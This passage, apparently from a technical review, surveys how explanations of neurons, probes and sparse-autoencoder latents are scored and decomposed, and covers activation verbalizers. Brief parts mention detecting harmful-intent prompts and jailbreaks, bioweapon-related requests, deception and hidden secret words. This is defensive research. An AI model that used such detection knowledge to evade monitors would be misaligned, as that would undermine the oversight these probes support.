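Only five scores passed: F1, correlation over all inputs, and three others that also account for both kinds of error. Most of the failures involved rare concepts. In simulations with concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the added labels. Oikarinen and colleagues added random labels to imitate an explanation that is too broad, and they got essentially the same results with real broader categories.

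Correlation passes or fails depending on the sample. Simulating a neuron on a whole corpus takes too much computation, so Bills and colleagues, and many after them, tested on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. On such a mixture, correlation behaves much like recall and often fails to expose an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident explanations. Huang and colleagues also found that the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts named in the explanations. According to the credits of the original OpenAI paper, one of its researchers had already noticed overly broad explanations.

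Another popular test has the opposite bias. A language model writes new texts that fit the explanation, and researchers check whether the direction is active on them. If the direction is active on numbered lists, "recipes" would still seem correct, because a model asked to write 50 recipes would probably write them all as numbered lists. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that no such test can reveal texts that activate the direction but don't fit the explanation.

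The sanity checks are only a minimum standard for a score. In a separate test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they knew, such as the final-layer neuron for each class, and measured how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect result would be 1. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for AUROC and 0.66 for correlation on top and random inputs.

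### Asking people instead

Human ratings often have the same flaw. Raters usually compare an explanation with the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether they match, which measures only recall. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to measure correlation over all inputs, but having three people label an entire image dataset for one explanation would have cost about $600. Labelling a small random sample is cheaper but nearly useless for a rare concept. In the example with the lists, 90 random texts would contain fewer than one active text on average.

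The researchers used importance sampling, which over-samples the informative inputs and then corrects for it. A correlation is the average, over all inputs, of the product of two numbers: how far the activation is from its mean and how far the concept label is from its own, both in standard deviations. Inputs with a large product, positive or negative, affect the average most. Because the labels weren't known in advance, the researchers estimated them with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They picked each image with a probability roughly proportional to the size of its estimated product, then divided its contribution by that probability so that over-sampled images didn't count too much. This gave the same precision as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

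The raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images. When a concept is rare, this error rate produces far more false positives than correct ones. If one such rater searched the 100,000 texts for the 200 recipes, they would correctly mark about 174 and wrongly mark almost 13,000 others. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings for each image with SigLIP's estimate, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

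The study tested five methods for explaining neurons in two image classifiers. The best method's explanations had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations. The two methods that use large language models averaged 0.12. The researchers attribute this partly to the methods' reliance on top inputs, because the explanations were too specific and did not describe weaker activations. Two of the researchers had developed the two best methods in earlier work, and the best one used SigLIP, which also guided the sampling. That method still came first when SigLIP was not used to combine the ratings, though the sampling was the same. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a short description may suit them less well than it suits a probe.

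### How far a measured score can be trusted

A score measured on a sample of texts can differ from the score over the whole source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the difference can be. They treat explaining a neuron as machine learning in reverse. In learning, we have labels and look for a function that matches them, and here we have a function and look for a concept that matches it. Standard results about test error therefore carry over. For the AUROC of a single concept that appears in a fraction ρ of n random texts, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

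√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

If a concept appears in 1% of texts (ρ = 0.01) and we want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin with 1,000 texts is 0.43, which makes the measured AUROC almost useless. With 100,000 texts, the margin is 0.04. If half of the texts contained the concept, the margin would be 0.09 with only 1,000 texts. This is partly why researchers like balanced test sets, even though these sets don't reveal when an explanation is too broad. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

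The margin grows if researchers try many candidate concepts on the same texts and keep the best, because that concept may have scored best by luck. With K candidates, δ becomes δ/K in the formula. For 1,000 candidates and 100,000 texts, the margin rises from 0.04 to 0.07. Researchers who write one explanation and then test it on new texts don't need the larger margin.

Yan and colleagues also offer a set of candidate explanations, instead of just one, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They build the set by resampling the data repeatedly and seeing how the best concept changes. If "recipes" and "numbered lists" fit a direction about equally well, a user would see both. The guarantees require a fixed list of candidates and texts drawn at random from one source. They don't extend to a different corpus, so an explanation of BERT's neuron 221 as a detector of questions about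 songs could have a narrow margin on Quora and still be wrong about Wikipedia.

In practice, scores vary with much more than the number of texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure for about 250 latents at a time in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of it at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. Reliability would be 1 if every latent kept its score, and it is around 0 if a latent's score in one run doesn't help to predict its score in the next. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

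| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores were robust to paraphrasing, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the ranking of the latents almost completely. With either score, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent can respond to something that appears in code but not on Wikipedia. That can't explain the instability between the Pile and C4, which are both collections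 of general web text.

None of this was visible in the mean detection score, which on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. The explanations also remained similar by standard measures of text similarity, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Reliability is low partly because the latents' scores are close together, so small fluctuations can reorder them. But a mean over hundreds of directions doesn't help someone explaining a single probe. The practical response is to repeat the procedure with several draws and report the spread of the scores.

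### What an average score can hide

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the average score of its latents, but Smith and colleagues argue that a plain average is misleading. They imagine an autoencoder in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct the rest of the activations. The plain average would be excellent, but most of the latents active on any given text would be uninterpretable. They therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score by how often it is active. For instance, if nine latents score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.1 and is active on 50% of tokens, the plain average is 0.82 and the weighted average is 0.11.

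Scores can also be high when a network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with versions whose weights they had randomized. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word looked different each time it appeared. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

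In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found a clear difference for single-layer transformers. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing the least reliable score for individual latents, but Heap and colleagues compared averages. Detection also gave similar results in the models for which Heap and colleagues report it.

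The explanations of the random networks can be correct. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find latents that are active on a single word. "Active on the word 'cat'" is then a correct explanation that is easy to write and test. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't grow with depth. They tested only one family of models and don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, but their result means that a high average score can't show that the latents reflect anything the network learned.

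Similarly, a high score for an explanation of a single direction doesn't show what the direction does in the network, because the explanation describes only which texts make it active. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron could be preparing the network to capitalize the next word, or it could be counting sentences, and "responds to full stops" would be equally accurate either way.

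## How is a probe split into parts that already have explanations?

A single sentence may not be enough to explain a probe. The probe trained on Spanish code and English prose had the direction a + b, which contains both features, but a language model that reads the probe's top-scoring texts may mention only the stronger one. Researchers can list the parts separately by expressing the probe in terms of a sparse autoencoder's latents, either by training a new probe on the latents or by decomposing the probe they already have. For some public autoencoders, they can then look up what each latent responds to on the website Neuronpedia, which publishes explanations produced by auto-interpretability.

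### Training a new probe on latents

A sparse probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are the strengths of a few latents. A dense probe, by contrast, takes in the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained sparse probes on 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Their procedure has five steps:

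1. Run the labelled texts through the language model and save the activation at the last token of each text.
2. Pass each activation through the autoencoder's encoder, which returns a strength z for every latent.
3. For each latent, subtract its average strength on the negative texts from its average strength on the positive ones.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences in either direction. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used 16 or 128, out of dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents.
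5. Fit a logistic regression to the strengths of those k latents, with an L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to exactly zero.

The explanations of the latents that still have a nonzero weight then describe the probe. A latent with a positive weight counts towards the positive class, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

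Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that the ranking in step 4 ignores differences in scale between latents, so a strong latent that hardly distinguishes the classes can push out a weak one that distinguishes them well. For example, a latent that averages 50 on positive texts and 48 on negative ones would outrank a latent that is always 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones. They report that correcting for scale improves probes with fewer than 32 latents and is unnecessary for larger ones. The correction matters most, then, for lists short enough to read. Smith and colleagues also tried letting the L1 penalty choose the latents and then refitting the classifier without the penalty, and got similar results.

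In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used an even simpler classifier, a decision tree, to detect requests related to bioweapons. The tree checks whether one latent is active, and the result determines which latent it checks next. A two-level tree used three latents, which responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens, to aerosols and to keeping a pathogen viable. The trees were easy to follow but performed worse than logistic regression.

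Sparse probes have also helped researchers find flaws in datasets. For instance, a latent for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice the lack of questions among their harmful prompts.

### Decomposing an existing probe

If a dense probe is already in use, its weights w are fixed, and the task is to rewrite its score. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a sum of latents plus a constant vector c, and it leaves a reconstruction error e:

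h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + e

Taking the dot product with w on both sides gives

w · h = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + w · e

The term w · c is the same for every text, so it can be added to the probe's constant b. A latent's alignment with the probe is w · d, and the latent adds its strength times this alignment to the score. The equation is exact as long as it includes w · e. Tiwari and colleagues leave that term out, so their equation is approximate.

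It is tempting to explain a probe by its most aligned latents, because computing alignments requires no texts at all. But alignment ignores how often and how strongly a latent is active. Take two invented latents:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment w · d | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Strength when active | 2 | 5 |
| Positive texts on which it is active | 2% | 60% |
| Negative texts on which it is active | 1% | 5% |
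| Contribution to the gap between classes | 0.9 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.018 | 0.2 × 5 × 0.55 = 0.55 |

The last row shows how much each latent adds to the gap between the average scores of the positive and negative texts. B contributes about thirty times as much as A, although its alignment is less than a quarter of A's. Explaining the probe by A would mean describing a feature that appears in one in fifty positive texts.

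The order of A and B can reverse for a single text. A adds 1.8 to the score when it is active, while B adds only 1.0, so A may well be the reason the probe flagged a particular email. The contributions also depend on the data used to calculate them, so A would matter much more if people later used the probe on texts where A was common. A latent that is equally strong on every text contributes nothing to the gap, however large its alignment.

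Real probes show the same discrepancy. Tiwari and colleagues also selected latents for their truth probe by contribution, using an algorithm that learned to reproduce the probe's scores from as few latents as possible. Only 3 of the algorithm's top 16 latents were also among the 16 most aligned, and removing the algorithm's 16 changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as removing the 16 most aligned.

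Training choices that barely affect accuracy can also change the list. Tiwari and colleagues trained several logistic-regression probes for truth that differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. All classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. The probe with the mildest penalty shared about 23 of its 30 most important latents with the unpenalised probe, but the one with the strongest penalty shared only about 4. A deployed probe still has a well-defined list because its weights are fixed, but that list may not describe the next version of the probe.

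The split is also ambiguous because the dictionary contains more directions than an activation has numbers, so many different sums of directions can produce the same activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that interpreting the strengths as the real underlying features requires a rule for choosing among these sums, usually a preference for sums with few active latents. A second autoencoder could satisfy the same rule and split the probe into different parts.

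### Why w should not go through the encoder

Another shortcut is to pass w through the encoder, as if it were an activation, and see which latents become active. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed why this is misleading, using a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the small model Gemma 2 2B.

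An encoder adds a fixed bias to each latent before determining whether the latent is active. The steering vector was much shorter than a real activation, so the biases dominated the result. Four of the steering vector's five most active latents were also in the top five for a vector of zeros. Making the vector longer didn't solve the problem, because real activations share a large component that the trained biases cancel. A steering vector lacks this component because it is a difference between activations.

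The encoder also can't return a negative strength. One latent was strongly active on the prompts that counted against corrigibility and inactive on the others, so its strength in the steering vector should have been negative. The encoder returned zero for that latent and activated a different one, which pointed in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.82) and was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

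Mayne and colleagues tested only steering vectors, but a probe's direction should cause the same problems, because it isn't an activation either and some features count against the positive class. The decomposition formula avoids both because only real activations go through the encoder and the alignments can be negative.

### A sparse probe explains only itself

A sparse probe is a new classifier, so a correct explanation of its latents may be wrong about the deployed dense probe. In the harmful-intent experiment, for example, the new jailbreaks and prompts hurt the probe built on about twenty latents more than the dense one. If both had relied on the same features in the same proportions, the new data would have affected them equally.

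Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader set of tests. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of probe and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding sparse probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test performance. It didn't help with few examples or unbalanced classes either, and when some of the labels were wrong, sparse probes on their own did no better than dense ones. On eight datasets they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dense probes usually performed better on the changed examples.

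Some evidence favors probes trained on latents over probes trained on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues translated their test requests into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in other formats. On these, a latent probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a raw-activation probe. Latent probes also did slightly better on ordinary test data when they used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the advantage on ordinary data came partly from a weak baseline. In their own tests, latent probes that used these highest strengths beat raw-activation probes on the last token for 19.6% of datasets, but for only 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also combine information from the whole text.

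Newer results are largely similar. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer type of autoencoder does only marginally better than older ones on the same 113 datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), latents from Gemma-2-27B were generally no better than raw activations for detecting deception, except in one setting that involved pressure to cause harm.

Smith and colleagues consider several reasons why sparse probes did worse in their experiment. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may also lack some of the directions that matter, or contain only blurred versions of them. And it may represent spurious features as clearly as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents does not stop it from relying on spurious features. The comparison also slightly favoured the dense probe, which benefited from training data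 they had repaired using latents.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of particles with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the validation tests for this property. A dense probe can add up many weak signals, and a short list of latents would leave most of them out.

### Latents with the wrong description

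Even when the list contains the right latents, their explanations may be wrong. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found the latent that best separated the two classes on its own and had GPT-4o describe it. In a task about Italy, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.989, so it clearly responded to Italian topics, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted that description would wrongly suspect that the probe relied on a spurious feature. Scoring the description on the probe's own texts would probably expose the error, because researchers' names would be a poor guide to which texts activate the latent.

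A description can also be accurate but too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues trained sparse probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested them on French translations. The most relevant latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and inactive on French. The description left out that the latent mostly detects the English phrase.

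They had first suspected that irrelevant latents caused the losses. For three tasks, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank a probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and then removed the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for another task, while the third task seemed to need all eight latents. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data, so most of the loss came from latents that sounded relevant.

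A latent that separates the classes well may not represent anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders with core parts frozen at random values, and sparse probes on their latents were still accurate. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a latent's description is correct, particularly when researchers chose the latent for its AUROC.

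### What the autoencoder leaves out

Explanations of latents can't cover the term w · e. Suppose a probe's average scores for the two classes differ by 1.0 and all the latents together account for 0.7. The other 0.3 comes from the reconstruction error, and the latents' explanations don't tell a reader what that part responds to. This share is easy to calculate for any probe, and an explanation by latents should report it.

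The error can be large. The autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used produced reconstructions with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations. A similarity of 0.89 means that the missing part is at least 46% as long as the activation. The effect on a probe depends on the error's direction, because an error perpendicular to w doesn't change the score.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the missing part matters for detecting harmful intent by training dense probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the originals, for a public autoencoder and for one they had trained further on chat data.

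| Autoencoder | Loss on held-out examples | Loss on new sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Public (GemmaScope) | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses are negligible on held-out examples but about twenty times as large on the new data, so testing only on held-out examples would wrongly suggest that the reconstruction had kept everything important. Since the original dense probe was almost perfect on the new data, a loss of 0.048 means that a random harmful request scores below a random harmless one about one time in twenty. The loss is probably larger there because the retrained probe could replace the missing information with other features that predict the label only in the original source.

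Bricken and colleagues trained a probe on the autoencoder's error alone. It performed about as well as probes on the latents or on the raw activations, so the error isn't just noise. Adding its predictions to the latents also closed the gap where the latents had done worse than the raw activations. They didn't investigate this further, but they suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly latents are active, which leaves a little of every active latent in the error. If so, the error contains much of the same information as the latents.

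### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on inputs that its explanation clearly covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a task with unambiguous answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and looked for the latents that best matched each probe.

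One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, specific to the word "short", was active instead. Its alignment with the probe was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it contributed about as much to the probe's score as the main latent usually does. The model also relied on this latent, since removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. But when Chanin and colleagues first took out the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, removing the rest had little effect.

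Absorption happens because sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with as few active latents as possible. To rebuild the activation for "short", an autoencoder could use one latent for the initial S and another for the word. But if the direction for the word already includes the direction for S, a single latent can reconstruct the activation just as well. A later version of *A is for Absorption* proves for a simple case that absorption always lowers the sparsity part of the training loss. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger and sparser autoencoders, and adjusting size and sparsity didn't eliminate it.

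This affects both ways of explaining a probe. A sparse probe that used only the main latent would miss "short", and its explanation would not show the gap. Decomposing the dense probe would give the correct total, but with a separate entry for "short". A reader could easily mistake that entry for a spurious dependence on one word, even though the probe treats "short" like any other word that starts with S. We can check first letters in a dictionary, but a latent that seemed to detect deception could have similar gaps that would be much harder to find.

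### Training an autoencoder for one classifier

General-purpose autoencoders learn to rebuild activations, regardless of which parts a classifier uses. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) instead trained an autoencoder for each classifier they wanted to explain. The classifiers were language models adapted to tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. Their method, ClassifSAE, combines three training objectives. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activation that the language model uses for its decision. A small additional classifier learns to reproduce that decision from only a subset of the latents. A penalty discourages latents from being active on more than 10% of texts. In the experiments, they used at most 20 latents as the final concepts. On news articles, these concepts included technology companies and cybersecurity.

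To test whether these concepts were sufficient, Le Bail and colleagues replaced the original activation with a reconstruction from the concepts alone and ran the rest of the language model. Averaged over four datasets, 96 to 98% of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model. Removing a single concept changed the decision for about 10 to 18% of the texts on which it was active. With HI-Concept, a competing method that trains directly for such effects, this figure reached 34% with one model. But HI-Concept's concepts were active on 39 to 62% of texts, compared with 8 to 10% for ClassifSAE, and the texts that shared a concept had less in common. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade off causal influence against interpretability.

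Training the autoencoder on the classifier's own data can make spurious features harder to find. If every complaint in the customer emails ends in a full stop, there is little benefit in learning separate latents for complaints and full stops. A single latent could combine them and preserve all of the classifier's decisions, and its examples would all look like complaints. An autoencoder trained on general web text is more likely to have a latent for full stops alone, because they appear there in every kind of text.

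## Can a language model describe a direction from the vector alone?

Ranked texts can only show features that occur in the corpus, and a decomposition can only list latents that the autoencoder has. An activation verbalizer describes the vector itself, so it needs neither a corpus nor a dictionary of latents when it is used. But almost all existing verbalizers were built to describe activations, and a probe's weights differ from an activation in ways that can make the description wrong.

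### Inserting the vector without training

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a language model without further training. The researcher writes a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, replaces the model's internal vector for that word with the vector to explain, and reads the model's continuation. This can work because every layer of a language model reads from and adds to the same running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. A vector from a late layer therefore keeps some of its meaning when the researcher inserts it at an early one.

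The output depends on the length of the inserted vector. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SelfIE on Llama-3.1-8B by inserting each vector at five lengths, from its original length to 50 times that, and counted only the best of the five explanations. Someone with an unexplained direction wouldn't know which one to keep.

### Training on questions and answers

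For LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what tone that model had been instructed to use. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on more varied data and called them Activation Oracles.

An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one question mark per activation as a placeholder, then a question in plain English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the vector h that the oracle already holds at the placeholder:

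h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the added part always has the same length as h. If h has length 10, then v = (3, 4), which has length 5, is added as (6, 8), and so is v = (30, 40). This is called norm-matched injection. Karvonen and colleagues had also tried replacing h, as in LatentQA, but the vectors at the placeholders grew during training, in one setting by a factor of 100,000.

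The oracles trained on about a million examples. In 600,000 of these, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions based on seven classification datasets, and 64,000 were questions about a model's instructions. After training, the oracles could recover some information that appeared in no input text. For instance, other researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

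### Rebuilding the vector from its description

Writing questions and answers requires someone to guess in advance what activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two adapted copies of the model under study together, a describer and a reconstructor. The describer receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short fragments of text. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, turns this description into a vector. The describer's reward is higher the closer this vector is to the original activation, so training favors descriptions that carry enough information to rebuild the activation.

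The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always returns the average activation. According to Šekrst and Geld, the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8. The two networks could score well by converging on a private code instead of readable English. To prevent that, the developers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the describer for drifting from the style it had learned.

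De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model that receives a direction and writes example texts instead of a description. Its reward is the highest cosine similarity between that direction and the original network's activation at any of the text's last 16 tokens. Anyone can check a text by running it through the network, and for a probe the check would be to compute the probe's score. Someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. Also, a text whose activation aligns with the probe's direction w at some token may not score highly at the token the probe uses.

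### Why a probe's weights are harder to describe

Unlike the length of an activation, the length of w is arbitrary, because multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the probe's classifications. This hardly matters for oracles and NLAs, which rescale their inputs to a standard length, though it would for SelfIE. After rescaling, the description can't be used to tell how strong a feature must be to change the probe's classification, because that depends on both b and the original length of w.

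Another difference is that w encodes a contrast. If a probe is trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, w points towards Spanish and code and away from English and prose. A description of w may cover only the positive side, so a researcher can also submit −w, which should yield a description of what counts towards the negative class.

A more serious problem is that w never occurs in a forward pass, and even a perfect verbalizer can mislead a reader who treats w as an activation. Suppose each activation has two numbers, both measured from their averages. The first is an email's anger plus its length, and the second is its length. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the anger, so a probe for angry emails could have w = (1, −1). But an activation of (1, −1) would come from an email with a length of −1 and an anger of 2. A verbalizer that described w as if it were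 an activation would report a short, very angry email, and "short" would be wrong because length has no effect on the probe's score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains this effect and discusses a remedy, the activation pattern Cov(h)w. Each entry is the covariance between one of the activation's numbers and the probe's score. In the example, the score is the anger, so if anger has a variance of 1 and varies independently of length, the pattern is (1, 0), which as an activation means an angry email of average length. The pattern was also more stable than the weights across five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping parts of the data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

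The pattern can mislead anyone looking for spurious features. If the angry emails in the collected data happened to be long, the pattern would include length, even though length doesn't affect the score. A description of the pattern is therefore partly a description of the dataset, while a description of w risks mistaking a correction for a feature.

### Tests on directions other than activations

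Researchers have rarely tested verbalizers on probe weights. De Schamphelaere and colleagues name such weights among the directions they want to explain, but their main experiments use other kinds of direction. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests probe weights with the logit lens, an older and simpler method that lists the vocabulary items a vector would make the model more or less likely to output. At every layer, the lists were unrelated fragments such as "agua", "Jules" and "blaze". The paper did not test a trained verbalizer, which might have done better.

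In De Schamphelaere and colleagues' experiments, the closest thing to a probe is the "read" vector of a rank-1 adapter, a small trained addition to a network. The adapter takes the dot product of the activation with the read vector and uses the result to push the network's output along a "write" vector. Like a probe's weights, the read vector comes from training a detector. The researchers trained 32 adapters to respond to a word such as "Norway" or "violin" and 16 to respond to a three-digit code, using similar words or codes as negative examples.

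For the words, 69% of the texts generated from the read vector named the trigger, compared with 49% of the best matches from a corpus of web text. Both figures use either the vector or its negative, whichever gave the better result. For the codes, no generated text named the trigger, even though the adapters had learned the codes. They responded to 95.3% of new prompts containing the right code and to only 0.1% of prompts containing other codes. So a detector can be precise even when the texts generated from its vector don't name what it detects.

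Results for steering vectors were much better. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 334 of them by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. They got another 119 by training a model towards particular behaviours. They then gave a language model eight outputs from one method and asked it to pick the right concept from ten candidates.

| Source of the eight texts | Difference of averages | Trained for behaviours |
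|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches among 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| New texts that contain the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

A difference of averages is a simple probe direction, so the results in the left column are encouraging, but they don't show whether the methods would expose a spurious feature. If all the texts about a concept had ended in full stops, the judge could have picked the right concept without anyone noticing the full stops. These vectors also avoid the problem with w = (1, −1), because a difference of averages contains no weights that only cancel something out.

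The directions of sparse autoencoder latents gave mixed results. Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of 512 latents. But explanations that a language model wrote from generated examples covered only 38% of the held-out texts on which the latent was active, compared with 71% for explanations written from corpus texts. The generated examples were too similar to each other, and NLA outputs did no better as examples. The generator also failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of latents for topics. The failures on lists and tables matter because spurious features often involve layout. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that other verbalizers would fail on the same latents, because a single direction may not determine the context in which the latent is active, but they haven't tested this.

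Verbalizers have also successfully described differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues took six models fine-tuned on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and gave an oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. An auditing agent that could read the oracle's answers typically identified the subject of the advice. It did about as well as when it used a method that needed tuning for each task.

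*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions reflect plus and minus signs. It combined the activations of three words, as in king − man + woman, and checked whether the description contained the fourth word of the analogy. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions did, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. This supports the suspicion that a description of w would leave out the negative class. However, adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the large component that all activations share, so these vectors resemble ordinary activations more than a probe's weights do.

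### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues trained verbalizers specifically on directions. They fine-tuned several models to take the direction of a Llama-3.1-8B latent and produce the latent's published explanation from Neuronpedia. They proposed the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

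The table's second column gives a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the output matched the published explanation of latents that were not in the training data. The other two columns give the correlation between real activations and those predicted from the description, for kinds of vector that the training didn't include.

| Explaining model | New latents | Whole activations | Activation differences |
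|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| SelfIE, best of five lengths | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The target model explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. Its descriptions of new latents predicted the latents' activations about as well as the published explanations did (correlations of 0.45 and 0.43). A description from the vector alone can therefore match one based on ranked texts, at least for the kinds of directions the model trained on.

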